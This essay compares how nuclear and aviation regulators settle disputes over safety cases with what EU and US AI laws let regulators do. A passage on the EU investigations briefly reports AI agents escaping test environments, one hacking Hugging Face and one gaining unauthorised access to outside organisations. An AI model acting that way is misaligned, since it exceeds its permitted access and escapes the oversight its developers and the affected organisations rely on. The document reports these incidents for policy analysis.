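Dallas especially recommends a "deep thin slice", which means examining a narrow part of the case in great detail. In the cooling example, an inspector might take the claim that a certain valve will open in an emergency and trace it from the summary to the calculation behind it, then to the test data behind the calculation. The inspector would then look at the valve itself, because the plant may not match the paperwork. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples and examine each one just as deeply.

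For checks on the plant itself, Dallas thinks three or four samples are generally enough. This is far fewer than in the clean test records discussed earlier. If one procedure in ten were faulty, four procedures picked at random would all be sound about two times in three. But inspectors do not pick at random, and Dallas expects weaknesses to come in groups, because a company that made one kind of mistake has probably made it elsewhere. An inspector who finds a weakness then takes more samples and checks each for the same weakness. The inspector should normally choose the samples. If the operator has to choose them, the inspector must make sure that the operator cannot pick favourable ones.

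Leveson worried that reviewers simply follow the author's reasoning. Dallas's partial remedy is for inspectors to decide what a good submission should contain before they read much of it, then compare the submission with their list and repeat the exercise as they learn more. This helps them notice omissions, which a passive reader is likely to miss and which Dallas considers often the most serious faults in a case.

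Inspectors should also ask for written evidence when the safety case depends on a spoken assurance, such as an engineer saying in a meeting that a problem has been dealt with. On less important points, they may accept someone's word, for example if the point is a plain matter of fact or the engineer is competent and authorised to vouch for it. The record should name whoever gave the assurance, partly so that they feel responsible for what they said.

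Inspectors decide whether a case is "adequate" mostly by comparing it with "relevant good practice", ONR's term for measures that regulators have already judged good enough in similar circumstances. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by published regulatory guidance, other written standards, and then established industry practice. ONR stresses that "good" does not mean "best", because the law does not require the highest standard. An operator may do something different if it can show that the result is at least as safe.

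Good practice saves everyone from arguing each question from scratch, and it probably prevents many disagreements. It helps less with new technology, where ONR says it is only a starting point and the operator has to provide a more detailed argument. An inspector of AI systems would often be dealing with new technology, with few earlier decisions to compare and a less reliable list of expectations.

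### Grading the case and making the decision

After a formal assessment for a permission, inspectors give the submission a colour rating. Dallas asks them to choose the best overall fit from a list of typical findings, and expects most operators to get green.

| Rating | Typical findings | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | Recommend permission |
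| Amber | The case has significant shortfalls, or a significant or systematic failure in its technical quality | Seek improvements and consider withholding permission |
| Red | The case has major inadequacies that need prompt action | Withhold permission, and order a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation |

The rating applies to the case as the operator formally submitted it. If ONR finds a serious gap and the operator fixes it, ONR may give permission, but the rating still reflects the gap. ONR then follows up the failure of the operator's own review to catch the gap. AI reviewers could easily rate safety cases the same way. If a developer corrects its safety case after an outside review and publishes only the final version, readers cannot tell how much of its quality came from the reviewer.

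ONR first judges whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and then decides separately how to respond. It may grant permission despite a shortfall if refusing would be disproportionate, or if a delay would raise the risk at another site. ONR can respond more harshly because of an operator's bad record, but cannot be more lenient because of a good one. It leaves out considerations that it lacks the authority or knowledge to judge, such as national security or maintaining the electricity supply, and records its judgement on compliance separately from the wider factors.

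This separation makes some disagreements easier to understand. An operator and an inspector might agree that a case is incomplete but disagree about whether a delay would do more harm than good. If the inspector recorded only "approved", a later reader might think the case had been convincing.

At ONR, a specialist inspector writes an assessment. Outside contractors may give technical advice but may not make regulatory decisions. The inspector in charge of the project or site is responsible for the permission. The recommended decision is recorded with reasons, and a manager with delegated authority then approves it. ONR also has procedures for internal peer review and for resolving professional disagreements among its staff.

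An inspector may later have to defend a judgement in court or at an inquiry after an accident. Dallas describes the standard for that judgement as an assessment that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have made. Two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions and both meet it. The standard makes inspectors keep good records and explain their reasoning, but it does not settle which of two reasonable views is right.

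### Offshore oil and gas

Britain's offshore operators also have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, they can leave out a safety measure only if its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. Like ONR, HSE doesn't define "gross", but it suggests looking at what was done in comparable cases.

In Britain and Australia, an operator may not run an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Australia's regulations require the case to be appropriate to the facility and to the work done there. The Australian regulator, NOPSEMA, can ask for more information while it decides. If it is not satisfied, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to revise and resubmit the case before a final rejection.

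A right to resubmit helps with handling disagreement because the regulator has to explain what is missing and the operator can then supply it. But the operator may learn what satisfies the regulator without learning much about its own installation. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

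ONR has seen a similar problem in nuclear power. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a new guide to safety cases that replaced two older ones. ONR hopes to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run their plants, and to discourage cases written mainly to get through the regulatory process. A shorter case would also be easier to review, provided the operator does not cut the parts an inspector would have questioned.

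### Whether inspectors reach consistent judgements

Dallas lists consistency among the aims of ONR's guidance but gives no data on whether inspectors achieve it. Measuring it would require comparing several inspectors' independent ratings of the same submission. Ordinary regulatory work does not produce such data, because each case is different and colleagues usually see the first inspector's verdict before giving their own.

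In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) wrote that many stakeholders wanted to resolve problems in how operators and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". It thought the current interpretation encouraged risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge and debate. The stakeholders have an interest in the outcome, and many would like cheaper regulation, so their complaints are weak evidence about how often inspectors would disagree. The complaints still suggest that decades of guidance and court decisions have not given the phrase an agreed meaning.

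The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, deals with the same problem. Industry representatives said it was hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that this sometimes led to overly cautious decisions or demands for more proof. In some cases the caution increased another kind of risk. The document recommends that operators and regulators discuss early on what evidence a decision will need, and stick to agreed positions unless circumstances change. It also says regulators should stay independent and avoid seeming to approve a project before they have formally assessed it.

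If a disagreement remains, the government recommends getting a second opinion, from a separate part of the organisation where appropriate. Either side can also raise it with more senior people, who should have the right expertise and not automatically back their juniors. A formal appeal is a last resort because it takes so long. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) adds that ONR has set up a team to run workshops for inspectors and industry, to clear up misunderstandings of ideas such as "relevant good practice".

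The taskforce wanted a single body to make the final decision on major nuclear issues. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government plans to have a Nuclear Commission fully working by summer 2028, with the power to resolve disagreements that regulators cannot settle themselves. The commission's ruling can end a dispute, but it may not persuade the experts who disagreed.

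## Disputes over safety cases in nuclear power and military aviation

A regulator's experts may disagree about a safety case long before an outside body has to rule on it. One inspector might think a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, while the colleague who checks the inspector's report thinks the system is adequate. In Britain, ONR's *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (2022) sets out how to handle such disagreements. ONR's *Compliance inspection operational experience guidance* still listed this version in August 2025, with a review due that November.

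### How ONR settles internal disagreements

An inspector who can't settle a disagreement by talking to colleagues and managers can send a written request to ONR's regulatory oversight manager. The request sets out the prevailing and alternative views, who holds each, and the arguments, evidence and judgements behind them. It also assesses what would happen if ONR did not adopt either view. ONR prefers both sides to agree on the text. The process stops if they resolve their disagreement while writing it.

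Having two people agree on a description of their dispute may be the most useful step, because they will probably notice if they have been using the same word differently. When they describe the consequences, they may also find that they agree on how likely a valve is to fail and disagree only on how much a failure would matter.

Within five working days, the oversight manager decides whether the request qualifies and appoints a "resolution manager" to arbitrate. The resolution manager is normally one level above the people who disagree and has not previously been involved in the subject in detail. He or she meets both sides, takes outside advice if necessary, and gives them a written judgement with its technical basis. More senior managers should keep out of the dispute because they may have to hear an appeal.

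ONR should put off the disputed decision until the process ends. Anyone who still disagrees has three working days to appeal to a more senior manager, and further appeals can go up to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, whose decision is final within ONR. The short deadline limits the delay for the operator but leaves a dissenter little time to answer a long technical judgement.

ONR tries to decide by consensus, which it defines as nobody objecting to the decision taking effect, even if some people disagree with parts of it. An inspector might think that a permission lasts slightly too long but not object. This is practical, since specialists seldom agree on everything. But a reported consensus doesn't show whether everyone was convinced or several people had doubts they chose not to press. The procedure requires a record of the competing views only once someone has invoked it.

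The procedure also does not apply to permissions that ONR has already granted. An inspector who comes to doubt a permission a week later must rely on the responsible manager to start a separate review.

### The American programme

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can challenge a draft by filing a "non-concurrence", or an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion". An NRC management directive sets out the process for differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023).

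| | ONR | NRC (differing professional opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can challenge | Decisions not yet in force | Established positions |
| Who examines the dispute | A manager with no detailed prior involvement | A panel, normally of three, including someone from the dissenter's list of names if there is one |
| Who decides | The same manager | Normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy |
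| Time to appeal | 3 working days | 15 business days |
| Final appeal | Chief Nuclear Inspector | Executive Director for Operations or, for some offices, the Commission |

The NRC panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it. The panel must then keep to those issues, and should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. Ignoring these protects an unpopular dissenter, and keeping to the summary makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question instead. The panel's report does not bind the decision-maker, who is usually defending their own office's position. ONR's arbitrator is more independent in that respect, but the NRC dissenter has a say in who examines the argument.

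When staff challenge a decision after it takes effect, the permission they dispute could easily expire before the challenge is resolved. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked the NRC for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions. The 2023 directive aims for a decision within 135 business days of a submission, which is much longer than 62 days.

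The NRC has since tried to settle disputes faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported in March that the agency now aims to resolve differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days. Staff assigned to a dispute will work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank disputes by safety importance. Staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, and Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also argued that differing views should not consume disproportionate effort.

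Most of these changes seem sensible, but the screening tool could cause trouble when the two sides disagree about an issue's importance. If the staff think a hazard is minor and a dissenter thinks it is serious, a ranking based on the staff's view would give the dissent little attention even if the dissenter is right. In trials of the faster process, the NRC resolved two non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether its decisions are as good as before.

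### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). His *Differing Professional Opinion* starts from a report submitted in 2011, in which PG&E concluded that three nearby faults could shake the ground considerably harder than the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest shaking the plant must withstand and still shut down safely. Peck argued that PG&E had to deal with this through its licence and that the NRC had failed to make it do so. He wanted both reactors shut until PG&E obtained a licence amendment.

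Most of the argument was about which calculation counted. PG&E's original licence application had examined three earthquakes, as Peck (2015), in *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, explains:

- The Design Earthquake had a peak ground acceleration of 0.2 g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.
- The Double Design Earthquake had a peak of 0.4 g. Peck took this to be the plant's safe shutdown earthquake.
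- The Hosgri earthquake, on a large fault offshore, had a peak of 0.75 g. PG&E had analysed it in response to a question from the NRC.

Peck argued that the plant's ability to withstand a peak of 0.75 g in the Hosgri earthquake did not show that it could withstand earthquakes on the newly studied faults, because PG&E had used more lenient assumptions for Hosgri. For instance, it had assumed that the plant's structures would absorb more of the shaking. According to PG&E's own calculations, the mechanisms that move the control rods would be under about twice as much stress in the Double Design Earthquake as in the nominally stronger Hosgri one. Peck thought PG&E had to test the new faults under the stricter method. By that method, an earthquake on one of them, the San Luis Bay fault, would stress equipment far beyond its approved limits.

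Peck submitted the dissent in July 2013. Emails and schedules in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* show what happened next. The NRC aimed to decide within 120 days but took 302, partly because the panel needed information from PG&E and partly because of a government shutdown. Peck objected that one proposed panel member, and then another, worked in the same division as a colleague who had largely shaped the NRC's position. The second joined the panel anyway. The decision went to the director of the office whose position Peck was challenging.

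The panel rejected Peck's main claim. It concluded that the plant needed no licence amendment because shaking from the Shoreline fault, discovered in 2008, did not exceed levels "evaluated in the [Diablo Canyon] design and licensing", according to the local newspaper New Times. But New Times' *Solid Ground* reports that the panel also credited Peck with exposing ambiguities in the licence. The panel found that the NRC had no formal guidance on evaluating new information about natural hazards, which had led to "differing interpretations".

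Peck appealed in June 2014. In September, Mark Satorius, then the executive director for operations, rejected the appeal, saying Peck had defined the licence too narrowly by leaving out the Hosgri analysis. Satorius also found no immediate or significant safety concern (Blood, 2014, *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown*, Associated Press).

More data about the faults could not have resolved this dispute. Peck told the programme's manager that it was "really not about seismic technical issues" and that he had assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct. He was asking whether the plant complied with its licence, and much of the NRC's answer was that the plant was safe. Satorius did answer the licence question, but had to rely on an interpretation of documents that the panel had found ambiguous. A reviewer of an AI safety case and the developer can also address different questions,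 if one is asking whether the model is dangerous and the other whether the developer has met its own policy.

The day after the appeal decision, the NRC published the whole case file, which it lists at 164 pages, with Peck's consent. The file included Peck's original submission, the panel's report, the first decision, the appeal, the office director's reply and the final decision, among other documents, so outsiders could compare the full arguments. NRC staff told Peck that the rules also allowed a dissenter to ask the agency to remove his name or keep the file private.

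Some critics thought the publication came too late. The Associated Press had already disclosed Peck's dissent in August, and in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the NRC of suppressing it for more than a year and then deciding in private. Confidentiality can protect a dissenter and give a panel time to think, but here the public learned of the dispute only through a leak, while the reactors kept running.

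The process did not persuade Peck. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014), he conceded that he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements, but said he was not fully convinced the NRC had got it right. The following January, he wrote to Senator Barbara Boxer that the agency had been more interested in justifying its past decisions than in addressing the issues he had raised. The plant's survival since then does not settle the matter, because the earthquakes in question are rare.

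A later dispute about the same plant was easier for outsiders to follow because both sides gave numbers. According to the NRC's summary, petitioners put the yearly chance of an earthquake damaging a reactor core at 1.4 in 1,000, while PG&E's estimate was 3 in 100,000, almost 50 times lower. The petitioners based their figure on how often they expected large earthquakes on thrust faults, where one block of rock rides up over another. Giving numbers didn't bring the two sides to agreement, but it drew attention to a question that geologists could study, of the kind that nuclear regulators often refer to expert panels.

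### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

In 2019 and 2020, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had to decide whether two reactors at Hunterston B, a Scottish power station that had been generating electricity since 1976, could restart while experts still disputed how long the reactors would remain safe. Each reactor core was a stack of thousands of graphite bricks, with vertical channels for the fuel and control rods. Years of radiation make these bricks crack, and nobody can replace them. The main worry was that a strong earthquake could shift a badly cracked core and distort the channels, jamming the control rods when operators needed them to shut down the reactor.

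The operator, EDF Energy, shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection in March 2018 and found that cracks were forming faster than it had predicted. It estimated from the channels it had examined that the core had about 370 cracks, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. EDF did not restart the reactor, and Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks, also stayed shut after an inspection later that year.

EDF argued that the old limit reflected how much cracking it had analysed so far, and that the core could tolerate far more. It supported this with computer models of the core in an earthquake and with tests at the University of Bristol, where engineers shook a quarter-scale model of a cracked core. In the new safety case, EDF proposed a working limit of 700 cracks and claimed that the control rods would still enter the core with more than 1,300. The reactors also had a backup system that could stop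 the reaction by injecting nitrogen.

ONR wanted EDF to show that the control rods would still enter the core in an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years. To do so, EDF had to predict how many bricks would crack before the next inspection, then how a core with that many cracks would move during one. The first prediction had already been wrong once, and the second relied on models that no real earthquake had tested.

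In August 2019, ONR let Reactor 4 restart, but only until it had produced a set amount of energy, which would take about four months. EDF then had to shut the reactor down, inspect the core again and get permission again. In late summer 2020, ONR allowed both reactors to run for about six more months each. By then EDF had announced that it would close the station by January 2022, which it did.

These limits made the disagreement much smaller. Graphite cracks as a reactor produces energy, so a cap on energy also restricts how many new cracks can form. An inspector who doubted EDF's forecast for the next three years could still accept it for four months. The next inspection would test the forecast, and if the reactor's safety margin was as large as EDF calculated, a bad result would come before the margin was used up. ONR could therefore decide about the next few months without deciding whether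 EDF was right about 1,300 cracks.

Ian Fairlie, a consultant on radiation, and David Toke, an energy policy researcher at the University of Aberdeen, said that any restart was too dangerous and that the worst accident could require the evacuation of Glasgow and Edinburgh. They objected mostly to how bad an accident could be, which a shorter run does little to change. A limit is also hard to trust when the operator proposes to double it just after exceeding it. EDF's explanation was reasonable, because the first limit was not the point at which the core would fail, but an operator could give the same explanation every time it exceeded a limit.

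The reactors closed without an accident, which is very weak evidence that ONR was right. If the earthquake in question happens once in 10,000 years, the chance of one during two years of operation is about 1 in 5,000, so EDF and ONR could both have been badly wrong about the control rods without anyone finding out.

A regulator could limit an AI model's release in a similar way, for example by permitting it for three months to a few customers, then requiring new tests. This would work best for dangers that grow gradually and that inspectors can measure. Graphite cracks slowly as a reactor runs, but a model may gain a dangerous ability in a day when someone connects it to a new tool. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

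### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had a recent safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the company that wrote it, the ministry's project team and an independent adviser had all accepted it.

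The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling, or from a leaking joint, and ignited on a very hot air duct at the bottom of a compartment next to a fuel tank. The danger had existed for decades and came from the aircraft's original design and later modifications, including the one that let it refuel in flight.

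The Nimrod safety case, which BAE Systems wrote between 2001 and 2005, should have caught the fire risk. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had identified a fire hazard in the compartment where the fire later started but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although Nimrods often leaked fuel. When the company presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it had not made this clear to the ministry. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and wrongly classed the fire risk as tolerable.

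The defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check the work, and had asked no intelligent questions at the important meetings. The ministry could therefore cite an independent review that had given it no independent evidence that the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. People who believe this will tend to see a safety case as paperwork. They may also explain away warnings, such as the hot air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. A long record without a disaster is evidence of safety, but it was weak evidence about a fire that needed a fuel leak and a hot surface in the same place at the same time. The record also gave all three organisations the same reason to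 overlook the danger.

Dallas's "deep thin slice" might have been enough for a reviewer to find this error, without any unusual theory of risk. An inspector could have picked the claim that fuel leaks were improbable, asked for the maintenance records and looked inside the compartment. More meetings between the same three organisations would probably not have helped, because none of them was arguing that the aircraft was unsafe.

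Leveson and other critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod crash. It is strong evidence that a safety case can give false assurance and that several organisations can approve one without examining it, but much weaker evidence that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. Decades of earlier checks under different rules had also missed the fire hazard. Investigators study crashes far more thoroughly than safety cases for aircraft that land safely, so the crash can't show how often safety cases miss a serious hazard, or how often writing one leads engineers to fix a hazard in time.

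Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people used them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers rather than try to prove that a system was safe. He also wanted them to be shorter and to be written with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The people who operated and maintained Nimrods knew that the aircraft leaked.

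## What AI law lets a regulator do when a case fails to persuade

A nuclear regulator that doubts a safety case can keep the reactor shut, but developers in the European Union and the United States do not need a regulator's approval to release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). A regulator that disagrees with the developer's judgement has to act after the release, and its powers to do so vary widely between laws.

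### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly risks of large-scale harm from a model's advanced abilities. Developers can comply by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can instead show compliance in some other way.

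The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes close to requiring a safety case. A developer must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, explains how the developer assessed and reduced each risk, and justifies in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also name some of the defeaters itself, by describing foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

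The developer may release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, but the developer decides what "acceptable" means. It divides each risk into tiers, based on what a model can do, and chooses which tiers it will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable and that the developer must define them in advance, so it can't relax its standard just before a release. These restrictions are useful, but a developer can still comply by setting a lax standard early enough.

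The chapter also calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. These rules put the burden of justification on the developer, but the AI Office does not have to accept the report before the model goes on sale.

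Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act if a report fails to persuade it. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluators can use an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or get access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

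The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is much less than proof that the model is dangerous. Article 93 does not repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, even though that is a harsher step. Withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect good evidence for it.

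The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The two sides could therefore settle on a safeguard while still disagreeing about the risk. If they can't settle, the Commission's decision stands unless the developer wins in the EU's courts. A legal challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a model could stay off the market while the case continues.

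### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

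As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

The main legal dispute may be about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. As in Peck's dispute over Diablo Canyon, the two sides could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about what the rules require. The investigations also began with incidents, so they may reveal little about how the Commission would treat a model report it found unconvincing.

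### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

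*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The evidence should later help legislators write better rules.

No regulator in California approves the framework or the model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company calls a risk "very low" and the state's experts think it is moderate, the company has probably not broken the law, provided its view was reasonable. British nuclear inspectors must also be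 able to show that their judgements were reasonable, but in California that standard protects the developer's judgement instead of the regulator's.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have let the attorney general challenge a developer's conclusion directly, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

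### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. They agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

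| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) |

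The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for completing the audit. The auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first. If an auditor finds a company's safety case unconvincing, the company can still release the model. How much the public learns about the disagreement may depend on the auditor's contract.

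According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. Until it does, the Accord's main effect on disagreements will probably be a record of them inside each company, which a board would find awkward to ignore.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal court. The Department of Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A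 single court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

"Imminent" might be the hardest part to prove. Commerce could have excellent evidence that a model can help people make a biological weapon, but no sign that anyone is about to use it for that.

Outside evaluators would assess developers every 180 days and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

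Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. A judge with no training in AI would therefore have to decide which experts to believe. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

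*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse. But he agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He compared the procedure to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, which is closer to blocking first and hearing arguments afterward.

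Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state laws. The main bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which also requires independent evaluation. Hashim prefers it to the draft because it sets standards for evaluators and would make a dangerous model easier to block. Congress has not passed the draft or the FRONTIER Act.

### Who has to prove what

| Regime | Criterion | Reviewer | Burden of proof | Route of appeal |
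|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk is "acceptable", by tiers the developer sets | AI Office, with outside evaluators | The developer justifies the release; the Commission must substantiate its concern to require it to reduce a risk | EU courts |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer follows its own framework and does not mislead | State agencies check disclosures | The attorney general must prove a violation | State courts |
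| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general must prove a violation | State courts |
| White House Accord | Internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | Auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | None in law | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Evaluator that the developer may pay, then a court | Commerce must prove the risk | Presumably a higher federal court |

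The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes the evidence. The sceptic in the earlier example ended up 67% confident that a model lacked a dangerous ability. If a regulator held that view and the law required the developer to raise its confidence to 95%, the model would stay off the market. If the regulator instead had to prove to a court that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, its 33% estimate would be too low and the developer could release the model. The two rules give opposite results whenever the regulator puts the chance of danger between 5% and 50%, and serious disagreements about AI risk could easily fall in that range. Real laws state these standards in words, so the boundaries would be less exact.

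A burden of proof is also harder to meet with little access to evidence. The Commission can demand documents and test a model before it makes its argument. Mowshowitz thinks that under Anthropic's draft, the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer picked. If so, Commerce would have to prove a danger using evidence that the developer largely controls.

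### Whether to require approval before release

Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model. The developer would then have a reason to run the tests the regulator cared about and to share unfavourable results. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that runs a more rigorous test mostly ends up with more unfavourable results to disclose.

Some mistakes also can't be reversed, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that ordinary weighing of harms and benefits is a poor guide when one possible harm is permanent loss of control over AI.

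Independent evaluation alone may change little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed by Rubio-Licht (2026) for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, thinks there must also be measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what evaluators find. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would reduce that risk. The question was about audits, though, and experts who want a model audited may not want a government to be able to veto it.

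The strongest worry about a veto is that officials will abuse it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected to the government singling out one company's models. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. A qualitative criterion makes this worse, because if the law lets a regulator refuse any model whose risk is not "very low", a developer will struggle to show that a refusal was political.

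Regulators might also not yet know enough to use a veto well, since AI has little established good practice. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

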